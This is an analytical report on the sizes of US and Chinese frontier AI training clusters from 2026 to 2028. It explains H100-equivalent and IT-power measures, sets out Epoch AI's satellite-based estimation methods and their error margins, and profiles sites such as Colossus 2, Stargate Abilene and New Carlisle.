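# US and Chinese frontier AI training clusters, 2026–2028: projected sizes and the ratio between them

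## How the size of an AI training cluster is measured

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. No single chip could finish this calculation in a useful time, so developers spread it over many thousands of accelerators, which are processors for the arithmetic of AI (Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, Huawei's Ascend). A training cluster is a group of accelerators linked by a network fast enough for all of them to work on the same job. A frontier cluster is one big enough to train the most capable models of its day.

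A bigger cluster can do more arithmetic in the same time, and models have tended to improve as developers used more arithmetic to train them. In mid-2024 the leading data centers had the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, then the standard chip for this work, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By November 30, 2026, the largest data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, had the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate. The 2025 article projected that if training runs kept growing at the same pace, the largest one in late 2027 could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. A large data center makes such a run possible, but its owner may prefer to use the capacity to serve customers.

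### Sites, clusters, fleets and training runs

News reports use "cluster" for anything from one hall of servers to everything a company owns. Epoch AI defines a site as one building or a group of neighboring buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, with a common chip owner or operator. The buildings may have no fast network between them. A cluster is a set of accelerators that can work together on one job, and a site may hold several. Usage varies even within Epoch AI. Under the criteria in its *Inclusion*, a "GPU cluster" only has to be on one continuous campus, while an "AI supercomputer" must have high-bandwidth links between its chips.

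Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which draws on SpaceX's stock-market filing, the site opened with a cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and later added a second cluster of 110,000 newer GB300s, with more to follow. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor all use the site, so its total of 1.5 million is an upper limit on what one developer could use for a single job there, and the real maximum is probably lower.

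A training run is the single computation that produces a model, or one stage of it. A run can use part of a site or span more than one. When Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, called the older Colossus 1 the largest "single-coherent cluster" in operation, they made an exception for Google because it trains across several data centers at once. The share of a cluster used in one run must be calculated separately.

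A fleet is every accelerator that a company owns or rents, at any location, and only part of it can be used for a single training job. The same is true of a country's total stock of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* works backward from the needs of Chinese AI services and estimates that the country has the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, of which about 128,000 are used for dedicated training. By the article's own account, much of this rests on guesses about how busy the chips are. Even so, the difference is about twentyfold, which is large enough to matter when comparing a national total with a single American site.

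Counting chips by owner and counting them by user can give different results. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 1, but Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all of them, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

### The H100-equivalent

The number of chips is a poor measure of a cluster's size because chips differ in computing power. Colossus 2's first cluster has about 110,000 Nvidia processors, and Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, but the Nvidia cluster's rated computing power is about three and a half times as high.

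The H100-equivalent, or H100e, puts different chips on one scale. The recipe in Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the data sheet: take the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and divide it by the peak speed of one H100, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. For a whole site:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

"8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers make arithmetic faster but less precise, and as far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit floating-point numbers. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100's 8-bit speed as 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, but that assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros that frontier training mostly does without, so Epoch AI halves the figure.

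On this scale, each GB200 or GB300 processor in Colossus 2 counts as about 2.5 H100e, and an Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76. The Ascend figure comes from Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of the institute's study of Horinger. Colossus 2 totals 1,475,000 H100e, which gives it a theoretical peak of about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations per second.

H100 equivalents (H100e) measure how fast a chip multiplies but not how fast it can fetch the numbers to multiply. ChinaTalk counts Chinese chips the same way for lack of a better unit, but warns that memory bandwidth, memory capacity and software also affect what a chip is good for. Epoch AI likewise writes that raw operations are "only half the story" when comparing Chinese and Western hardware.

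### IT power, and how to turn it into compute

Outsiders can rarely count a site's chips, but they can often work out how much electricity it can use. The figure they want is IT power, the electrical capacity available to the AI servers, network and storage. Total facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment. Epoch AI converts between the two by assuming that total power is 1.2 times IT power for the giant cloud companies and 1.4 times for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site. The 99 sites in its database at the end of November had 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total facility power, a ratio of 1.3.

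Colossus 2's first cluster illustrates the conversion between chips and power because the company disclosed both. The filing lists 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 MW, which Epoch AI interprets as the power of the AI servers alone, or 1.9 kW per processor. The network and storage add 14%, bringing IT power to 210 × 1.14 = 239 MW. At about 2.5 H100e each, the processors total 278,000 H100e. Dividing by 239,000 kW gives about 1.16 H100e per kilowatt of IT power.

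When a site's chips are undisclosed, analysts reverse the calculation and estimate compute from power. They divide the site's IT power by the power needed per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment. For most non-Nvidia chips, they take this to be 1.74 times the chip's rated power. A site with 100 MW of IT power and 1,000-watt chips would then hold about 57,000 chips, and multiplying that number by the chip's H100e value gives the site's compute. The result depends heavily on which chip the analysts assume the site uses.

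The table sets out the result for seven sites. The estimates are all from Epoch AI, and the last column is simple division.

| Site | Chips | Date | H100e | IT power (MW) | H100e per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Nvidia, including B300 | Nov 2026 | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1.24 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia B200, B300 | Nov 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1.18 |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | June 2026 | 276,000 | 340 | 0.81 |
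| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon Trainium | Nov 2026 | 818,000 | 1,037 | 0.79 |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Ascend 910C | Oct 2026 | 123,000 | 221 | 0.56 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Ascend 910C, 910B | Nov 2026 | 81,000 | 170 | 0.48 |
| Zhangbei, Hebei | Nvidia H20 | July 2026 | 32,000 | 169 | 0.19 |

Compute per gigawatt varies between clusters. At the ratio of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, 1 GW of IT power supports about 1.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e). At the ratios of two sites in Inner Mongolia, it supports about 560,000 (Ulanqab) and about 480,000 (Horinger). The H20, a chip that Nvidia cut down to meet US export rules for China, provides even less compute per gigawatt. US sites also rank differently by power than by compute, since Amazon's New Carlisle site has more power than Stargate Abilene but less compute.

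The compute-per-watt ratios for the two Inner Mongolian sites are partly assumptions. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Huawei Horinger* estimate power from the cooling equipment, then estimate compute from that power and what Epoch knows of Ascend chips, so the ratios largely reflect its assumptions about the chip. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) provides better evidence by comparing the hardware directly. It found that Huawei's 910C system delivers 2.6 times less compute per watt than Nvidia's GB200 system, close to the 2.1 to 2.5 times that separates Colossus 2 from the two Chinese sites.

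Compute-to-power ratios also change over time. By Epoch AI's count in June 2026, the compute record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power record has doubled every ten months. Together, these rates imply that compute per watt at the record-holding sites has grown by roughly 40% a year. But a newer chip does not guarantee a gain. Building 6 at Horinger, due to open in early 2028, will use Huawei's Ascend 950, which Epoch AI estimates is equivalent to roughly half an H100, and the projected ratio for the whole site falls to 0.40.

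### How outsiders estimate a site

Large AI data centers are hard to hide because they produce so much heat. Epoch AI's analysts look in satellite images for three features that together distinguish these data centers from warehouses: cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. In China the substation is often inside its own building, with only the cables visible. The analysts then identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. They convert these measurements into megawatts of heat using a statistical model they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then divide by an overhead factor to get IT power, because lights and power supplies also give off heat.

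At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and their cooling-tower model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the site listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the same model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The analysts later learned that the equipment there was of a different type.

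Paper records supply much of the remaining information. US developers usually need an air-quality permit for diesel generators or gas turbines, and the application often lists their number and size. Companies sometimes publish chip counts, which the institute trusts more than its cooling model. Otherwise it uses its estimates of which chips each company bought in the previous quarter. It then compares the available figures. For Stargate Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of total facility power per building, and the analysts chose 147 MW. At Horinger, the estimate from cooling was 286 MW, compared with a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators, Xataka reports.

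Other groups can check these estimates against a site's power supply. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, which uses satellite images from May 2026, puts the capacity of the power plants serving Colossus 2 at about 1,300 MW. Dividing by the usual 1.4 leaves about 930 MW for IT equipment, close to Epoch AI's mid-June figure of 946 MW. Power plants normally keep some capacity in reserve, so the two estimates may agree slightly less closely than these figures suggest.

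To judge whether finished buildings at Horinger were running, Epoch AI looked for colored streaks from spinning fans, water vapor above the cooling towers and cars outside. In March 2026, Building 4 had its cooling towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it as running until May. Where no such sign is available, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating three months after construction ends.

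### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI says that its estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That gives a range of 890 to 1,740 MW for Colossus 2 and 120 to 240 MW for Horinger. The ratio between two sites' estimates is less certain. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the estimated ratio is within a factor of about 1.6 of the true ratio 80% of the time. An error in the cooling model that affected both sites equally would cancel out of the ratio.

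The estimate also depends on a guess about which chips a data center uses, and this can matter more than the power estimate. In June 2026, Epoch AI's table listed Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100e. A month later, its page *Alibaba Zhangbei* listed 32,000. The later figure is based on H20s, while the earlier one would require chips roughly as efficient as those in Colossus 1, so the most likely explanation is that Epoch AI changed its view of which chips are installed. The fourfold revision is far outside the stated error, which covers only power.

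Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026, that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Sites under 100 MW are the easiest to miss. The cooling model does not work for some larger facilities, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious outdoor fans but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Analysts also know less about planned sites in countries where fewer permits are available. An unreported large site in China would make the US lead look bigger than it is. Missing sites affect estimates of fleets more than estimates of the biggest site, because the biggest sites attract the most attention.

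A completed building can also be partly empty. For Horinger, Epoch AI multiplies capacity by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use in the surrounding district. That would explain why it expects 216 MW there once a fourth building opens, although the cooling could support 286 MW.

### Announced, planned and operational capacity

Operational capacity is what a site can run today, planned capacity is what it should be able to run once current construction is finished, and announced capacity is what the company has promised. The Ulanqab campus, which ByteDance may be using, is part of a 10 GW project that is meant to produce three gigawatt-class clusters by 2036. Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach 700 MW in late 2027. It now runs at 221 MW, about 2% of the capacity announced for the whole project.

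Rankings of American sites change just as much with the choice of measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by present and by planned IT power. Microsoft's Wisconsin site, with 2,263 MW due in 2028, is first by planned power but was not among the five largest operating sites. Comparisons also depend on the date of the figures. The ranking by present power, dated November 6, put New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, but by the end of the month Epoch AI had raised Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW. Horinger's compute was 7% of Colossus 2's when the institute published its study on November 6, and 5.5% on the figures from three weeks later.

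In China, data center buildings may also be finished before there are enough chips to fill them. Tom's Hardware, reporting on a 1 GW data center for the Chinese developer Z.ai, observed that China can put up the building much faster than it can make the processors.

### Where headline figures mislead

Published power figures often don't specify what they include. Colossus 2's first cluster can correctly be described as 210 MW counting only the servers, 239 MW of IT power, or about 335 MW with cooling and other overhead, which is the IT power multiplied by the usual factor of 1.4. A "1 GW data center" could therefore have 1 GW for its computers or, if the figure covers the whole facility, as little as 710 MW. Epoch AI estimates that average power draw is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

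Speed figures depend on the number format. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei advertised its planned Atlas 950 SuperCluster at 1 zettaflops (10²¹ operations per second) in 4-bit arithmetic and 524 exaflops in 8-bit. The 8-bit figure is equivalent to about 265,000 H100e, while dividing the 4-bit figure by the H100's 8-bit speed would wrongly give 505,000. Chip counts can also be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs, but in Epoch AI's experience, industry sources who mention 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 single GPUs.

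H100e measures peak speed, and real jobs fall short of it by different amounts on different chips. The Ascend 910C has 76% of an H100's speed on paper. Researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek put it at 60% of an H100's speed in inference, the running of a finished model, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*. Using 60% instead of 76% would reduce Horinger's 81,000 H100e to about 64,000. But the inference result is weak evidence about training, where thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and the network and software matter more.

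## The largest US sites operating at the end of 2026

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that five American sites had more than 750,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) each. Together they had about 4.85 million H100e and 4.4 GW of IT power, more than a quarter of the power at all the sites Epoch tracks. According to its timelines, none of the five had AI computing running before June 2025.

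| Site | Chip owner | Users | First compute | H100e | IT power (MW) | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Oct 2025 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,824,000 H100e, Feb 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | Sept 2025 | 1,019,000 | 824 | None |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | June 2025 | 818,000 | 1,037 | 1,746,000 H100e, March 2028 |
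| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | Oct 2025 | 770,000 | 676 | 843,000 H100e, Jan 2027 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft (both likely) | Oct 2025 | 769,000 | 636 | None |

For record-size sites, Epoch AI expects its compute estimate to be within a factor of 1.3 of the actual figure about 80% of the time, and its start dates to be right within three months. New Carlisle, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta could therefore rank in any order. Colossus 2's lead over Abilene is more certain, with roughly a one in ten chance that Abilene is actually larger if the errors are independent.

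In June, Epoch AI expected a campus at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 990,000 H100e by mid-November. It was not among the five largest sites at the end of November, so it is either late or smaller than expected.

### Colossus 2

Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) report in *xAI's Colossus 2* that SpaceXAI, then called xAI, bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis and 100 adjacent acres on March 7, 2025. By August 22 they counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site, about 200 MW of cooling, and wrote that xAI had done in six months what took Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Crusoe 15 months in Abilene. The comparison is a little unfair because xAI started with an existing warehouse, while the Abilene builders had to clear land first.

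The Greater Memphis Chamber said in May 2025 that xAI would not put gas turbines for Colossus 2 in Memphis. Instead, xAI bought a disused Duke Energy power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where state regulators let it run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. Medium-voltage lines connect the plant to the data center, which has Tesla batteries beside it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found seven 35 MW turbines running at Southaven in September 2025. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out many of the turbines, expected to have over 1.1 GW of them working for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, including about 240 MW at the older Colossus 1. In May 2026, Cleanview used satellite images to count about 1,300 MW for Colossus 2 alone, which suggests that xAI moved well ahead of that schedule or found other suppliers.

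The turbines are also a legal risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that xAI was running them in violation of federal law, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, warned investors in its IPO filing that injunctions or revoked permits could hurt its AI operations.

That filing, known as an S-1, also makes Colossus 2 the best-documented of the five sites. SpaceX listed the chips and megawatts of each phase on page 76, and Epoch AI matched the phases to satellite images:

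| Date | Phase in the S-1 | Total processors | Total H100e | Total IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 19, 2025 | 110,000 GB200, 210 MW | 110,000 | 278,000 | 239 |
| Apr 6, 2026 | 110,000 GB300, 220 MW | 220,000 | 556,000 | 490 |
| June 15, 2026 | At least 220,000 GB300, over 400 MW | 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 |

The later totals use the same conversion that Epoch AI used for the first cluster, so 830 MW of server power across the three phases corresponds to 946 MW of IT power.

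The evidence for the dates gets weaker down the table. In October 2025 there were about as many chillers as 110,000 processors would need, and the turbines at Southaven looked connected. By April 2026 SpaceXAI had finished a first array of large dry coolers and about half of a second. SpaceX described the June phase in the filing as the "next phase of expansion", but Epoch AI concluded from its own estimates that the company had completed it. It found cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and generation for about 900 MW. Both are slightly below 946 MW, though well within the usual error.

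The 300 MW that Epoch AI added to its estimate during November is almost exactly half of the next stage, which it had projected in August for February 2027. The simplest explanation is that part of Building 3 started early, but the end-of-month summary gives only the new total, so this increase is less certain than the earlier ones. The rest of the stage would bring the site to 1,824,000 H100e and 1,531 MW. Epoch AI expects permanent cooling for about 1,390 MW by then and assumes that mobile coolers will cover the remaining 140 MW.

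Elon Musk's own timetable was faster. In January 2026 he advertised Colossus 2 as the first AI facility to consume a gigawatt, with 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. Epoch AI's analysts found about 350 MW of cooling, too little for that many chips even in winter, and expected the site to reach 1 GW by May, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026). Including the usual 1.4 multiplier for cooling and other overhead, the site drew up to about 690 MW in April and 1,320 MW in June. It therefore reached a gigawatt up to five months after the announcement, close to the analysts' forecast. The site probably passed 550,000 chips in November, some ten months after Musk's claim, since the November figure corresponds to about 584,000 processors.

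Epoch AI estimates the full capital cost of SpaceXAI's first two clusters at the site at $18.6 billion. At the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays for computing, SpaceX would take about 15 months to recoup that, before any running costs. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* concluded that SpaceX could recoup its spending in under a month, based on the $2.7 million per megawatt that SpaceX reported for the two clusters in an earlier draft of its S-1. At 430 MW, that comes to about $1.2 billion, which can't include the chips.

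### Stargate Abilene

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, the $500 billion program of data centers for OpenAI. Oracle owns the chips, Nvidia GB200s and probably some newer B300s. The campus has eight buildings of the same 103 MW design, so it is easier to track than the other sites. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

Crews began clearing land at the end of May 2024. Building 1 was fully running in late September 2025, with about 50,000 GB200s, and Building 2 followed around Christmas. Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished from above in March 2026, but on April 22 Oracle was still reporting only 200 MW in operation, so the analysts dated their start to late May. Building 4 had been due by March according to a regulatory filing, so it was about two months late. On September 10 Clay Magouyrk of Oracle told investors the company had delivered six of the eight buildings,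 or 618 MW, to its customer.

Oracle gave no start date for Abilene's Buildings 7 and 8, so Epoch AI estimated one by comparison with Building 3. In March, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch AI assumed Building 3 had needed seven more months from that point and arrived at November 1. But its own timeline has Building 3 starting in late May, eight months after September, so a consistent estimate would be about November 24, still before the end of the month. If the last two buildings were late, Abilene would have only 764,000 H100e and would drop from second place to fifth, a few thousand H100e behind Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta.

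The site draws power from the grid, which includes local wind power, and from gas turbines on the campus. Building 1 first drew power from a 200 MW substation that dates from 2022, and a 1 GW substation was nearly complete in January 2026.

Abilene has reached its planned size of 824 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft then joined Crusoe to develop the adjacent 900 MW. Including cooling and other overhead, the eight buildings come to 147 MW each, or almost 1.2 GW in total, and Microsoft's 900 MW makes up the rest of the 2.1 GW.

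Epoch AI's June table listed this expansion as a separate site, with Microsoft owning and using the chips. It projected 740,000 H100e there in September 2027 and 1.5 million in November 2027. Crusoe is involved in both projects, and Epoch AI's definition of a data center allows sites to be grouped by a shared operator as well as by a shared chip owner. A stricter reader could therefore count the two as one campus of about 2.5 million H100e, though OpenAI and Microsoft would still have separate machines.

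### New Carlisle and Project Rainier

Project Rainier is Amazon's program of data centers for Anthropic. Its core is a campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs on Amazon-designed Trainium2 chips. Each Trainium2 provides only about 0.6 H100e, so the campus needs far more chips than rival sites to reach the same computing power.

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that Amazon was clearing land from February 2024 and had Buildings 1 to 7 running by June 23, 2025, with 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). In October 2025, the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said in an interview that about 500,000 chips were already in use in Indiana, which is consistent with seven buildings operating. The campus reached 471,000 H100e in December and 686,000 in March 2026, when Buildings 12 to 16 opened.

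Buildings 17 and 18, the latest addition, brought the site's total to 818,000 H100e and 1,037 MW. Epoch AI estimates that they started running on October 19, 2026. Its rule of thumb is that a building starts running five months after its roof is complete, and it added four months because generators and cooling units were still being installed in June. The June edition of its data had put the start at June 21. No photograph or company statement confirms the October date. If the two buildings were not yet running, the site had 686,000 H100e and would rank last of the five.

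The compute estimate also depends on which chips Amazon used there. The earlier buildings have about 0.75 H100e per kilowatt, whereas Buildings 17 and 18 have about 1.04, the same as the next phase. The analysts assume the next phase uses the newer Trainium3, so they seem to have assumed the same for these two buildings.

According to AWS's account in DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), the campus became "fully operational" in October 2025, with 30 buildings drawing 2.2 GW planned. At that point seven buildings were running at about 480 MW including overhead, less than a quarter of the plan. Epoch AI notes that some companies call a site operational when it is drawing power, and others when its computing clusters are online. The article dates the start of construction to September 2024, which makes the project look quicker than it was, since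 the first seven buildings took about 16 months from the first land clearing.

The planned full size has not been reduced. Buildings 19 to 32 would bring New Carlisle to 1,746,000 H100e and 1,925 MW of IT power (about 2.3 GW with overhead) in March 2028. Epoch AI took the power figure from an air-quality permit filed in May 2026, when foundations were visible. It estimated the date by assuming the new buildings would take 22 months from that stage, as Buildings 1 to 16 did.

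Amazon has other campuses for Anthropic in Mississippi. Epoch AI's June table lists the Madison Mega Site at 210,000 H100e and projects 510,000 for September 2026. Ridgeland had 170,000 in May 2026 and should reach 630,000 in September 2027. If Madison's expansion was finished on time, the three campuses together had about 1.5 million H100e at the end of November 2026, slightly more than Colossus 2, but in two states about a thousand kilometers apart.

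### Meta Prometheus

Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, has the most unusual layout of the five. Meta spread the chips along the whole length of a business park, in ordinary data center buildings, space leased from other operators and long weatherproof tents, instead of building one set of matching halls. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that the site uses Nvidia B300 chips.

Building 1 was running in October 2025 with 87,000 H100e, and five more buildings brought the site's total to 419,000 by January 2026. Capacity then did not grow for months. The tents were up by May, but the dedicated gas plants they needed for power, Socrates South and Socrates North, were not ready. On August 31, a drone with an infrared camera flew over the southern group of tents. The roof vents of four of the six tents glowed, and turbines with 138.8 MW of Socrates South's 200 MW capacity (69%) were operating.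 The share of tents in use closely matches the share of turbine capacity in use, which makes this unusually good evidence. It puts the site's total at 536,000 H100e.

The end-of-November figure of 770,000 H100e is less well supported. It assumes that both plants were fully working by November 30, which would power the last two southern tents and six northern ones. Epoch AI based the date on documents that variously mention the third quarter, "late 2026" and November. A drone flight on September 8 showed a full set of turbines at Socrates North, none of them running. A delay of a few weeks there would leave Prometheus, which the summary lists fourth, between 536,000 and 770,000 H100e.

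Of the five sites, Prometheus has also fallen the furthest behind earlier forecasts. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected it to have a million H100e by October 1. In its October edition, Epoch expects that level in July 2027, about nine months later, when Vantage, a data center developer, should have finished three more buildings. A last set of tents, which also depends on a gas plant, would bring the site to 1,164,000 H100e and 1,022 MW in mid-2028.

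Prometheus also did not become the first gigawatt-scale data center. Redact's *Full list of known and upcoming Facebook datacenters as of May 2026* (2026), a list on a software company's blog, had described it that way and listed it as coming online in 2026. Epoch AI counts a site as gigawatt-scale once its total power, including cooling, reaches 1 GW. By Epoch's usual overhead factors, New Carlisle passed that mark first, in March 2026, and Colossus 2 followed by June. Prometheus had about 810 MW at the end of November and should pass 1 GW around July 2027.

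### Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta

Fairwater Atlanta is in Fayetteville, Georgia, on a 615-acre campus that the developer QTS is building, according to public records cited in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft’s newest AI ‘superfactory’ opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). Microsoft owns the site's GB200 chips, and it probably both uses the site itself and provides it to OpenAI for training.

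Microsoft had set no public deadline for Fairwater Atlanta, which it unveiled only after the site began operating in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, Buildings 1 and 2 had 388,000 H100e then. Buildings 3 and 4 brought the total to 769,000 H100e and 636 MW in mid-June 2026. The June date is an estimate because the latest satellite images, from May, still showed equipment scattered around Building 4. Land clearing began in April 2023, so the first two buildings took two and a half years, compared with less than eight months for Colossus 2's first cluster, counted from the purchase of its warehouse.

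The site is unusually dependent on the grid. Converge Digest's *Microsoft details network silicon and data center architecture* reported that Microsoft chose a highly reliable grid connection instead of the usual duplicate supplies, aiming for 99.99% availability at the normal cost of 99.9%. This avoids the long wait for gas plants that delayed Prometheus.

Epoch AI projects no further stage for Microsoft's Atlanta campus. Two more buildings are under construction there, but their tenant is unknown. Microsoft plans to expand by connecting sites. Its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network linking the Atlanta campus to a sister site in Wisconsin so that they can train models together. If the link works as described, Microsoft can use more computing power for a single training job than the Atlanta campus has on its own.

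### How fast the largest site has grown

In August 2024 the largest site was a Google data center in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100e. The table lists the sites that have been the largest since then, using Epoch AI's June data and its later revisions for individual sites. The last column is calculated by division.

| Date | Largest site by compute | H100e | IT power (MW) | H100e per kW |
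|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | 237 | 0.34 |
| Sept 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | – | – |
| Feb 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 278 | 0.72 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 398 | 0.75 |
| Oct 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 | 321 | 1.21 |
| Dec 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 | 626 | 0.75 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 | 910 | 0.75 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 1.18 |
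| Nov 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1.18 |

The June data also showed Prometheus holding the record in February and May 2026, with up to 760,000 H100e. The October revision cut its capacity in both months to 419,000 H100e, less than New Carlisle had at the time, so Prometheus does not appear here.

Ben Cottier of Epoch AI got the seven-month doubling time for compute by fitting an exponential curve to the records up to May 2026, which showed growth of 3.3 times a year. The sample is small and each point is uncertain. When he varied the sizes and dates at random 1,000 times, 90% of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or doubling times of about ten to five months. The revisions have changed the result little, as the same kind of fit to the nine rows above gives a doubling time of about 6.6 months. Extending Cottier's curve to the end of November gives about 1.46 million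 H100e, almost exactly the figure for Colossus 2.

The ten-month doubling time for power, or growth of 2.3 times a year, comes from a September 2026 analysis by Axel Campos and Cottier, also of Epoch AI, who started from Papillion's 237 MW.

Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, which accounts for the gap between the two rates. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, which matches the gain in compute per watt that the two rates imply. The two Colossus sites show the effect within one company. In February 2025, Colossus 1, then filled with H100-generation chips, needed about 1.4 kW of IT power per H100e. Eight months later, the first GB200 cluster at Colossus 2 needed less than 0.9 kW.

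The match is partly luck, because compute per watt at the record sites has changed unevenly. It has grown about 70% a year since Papillion, the starting point, which was very inefficient, but closer to 30% a year since Colossus 1 in February 2025. The power and compute records can also belong to different sites. In early November, New Carlisle led in power and Colossus 2 in compute.

Leading systems have grown somewhat faster since 2024 than they did before. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that their performance had doubled every nine months, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. The dataset covered only 10–20% of existing capacity, so it may have missed some leaders. The faster growth since 2024 comes mostly from the number of chips. Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had the equivalent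 of about 584,000 GB200s or GB300s in November 2026. Between those dates, the number of chips grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year and the performance of each by about 1.5. At that rate the largest site would have about 1.9 million H100e in late February 2027, slightly more than the 1.82 million projected for Colossus 2 when Building 3 is complete.

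## US sites due in 2027 and 2028, and what could delay them

Epoch AI expects four American sites to pass Colossus 2's planned 1.8 million H100e between October 2027 and May 2028, and a fifth at the end of 2028. The table gives the latest estimate for each. The dates are for the whole planned site, but parts of most sites should start earlier. Rubin is Nvidia's successor to Blackwell.

| Site | Full capacity | IT power (MW) | H100e | Chips | Construction status |
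|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight, Texas | Oct 2027 | 1,006 | 2,011,000 | B300, then Rubin | Work under way on all six buildings (April 2026) |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Nov 2027 | 1,133 | 2,251,000 | B300 and Rubin | Three of seven buildings finished outside, none running (Oct 2026) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Jan 2028 | 1,632 | 4,143,000 | Probably Rubin | Two buildings roofed, cooling well advanced (April 2026) |
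| Fairwater Wisconsin | May 2028 | 2,263 | 4,528,000 | B200, then probably Rubin | One building running, nine at the grading stage (May 2026) |
| Stargate New Mexico | Dec 2028 | 1,750 | 5,104,000 | Probably Rubin or later | Structural work, no finished roofs (June 2026) |

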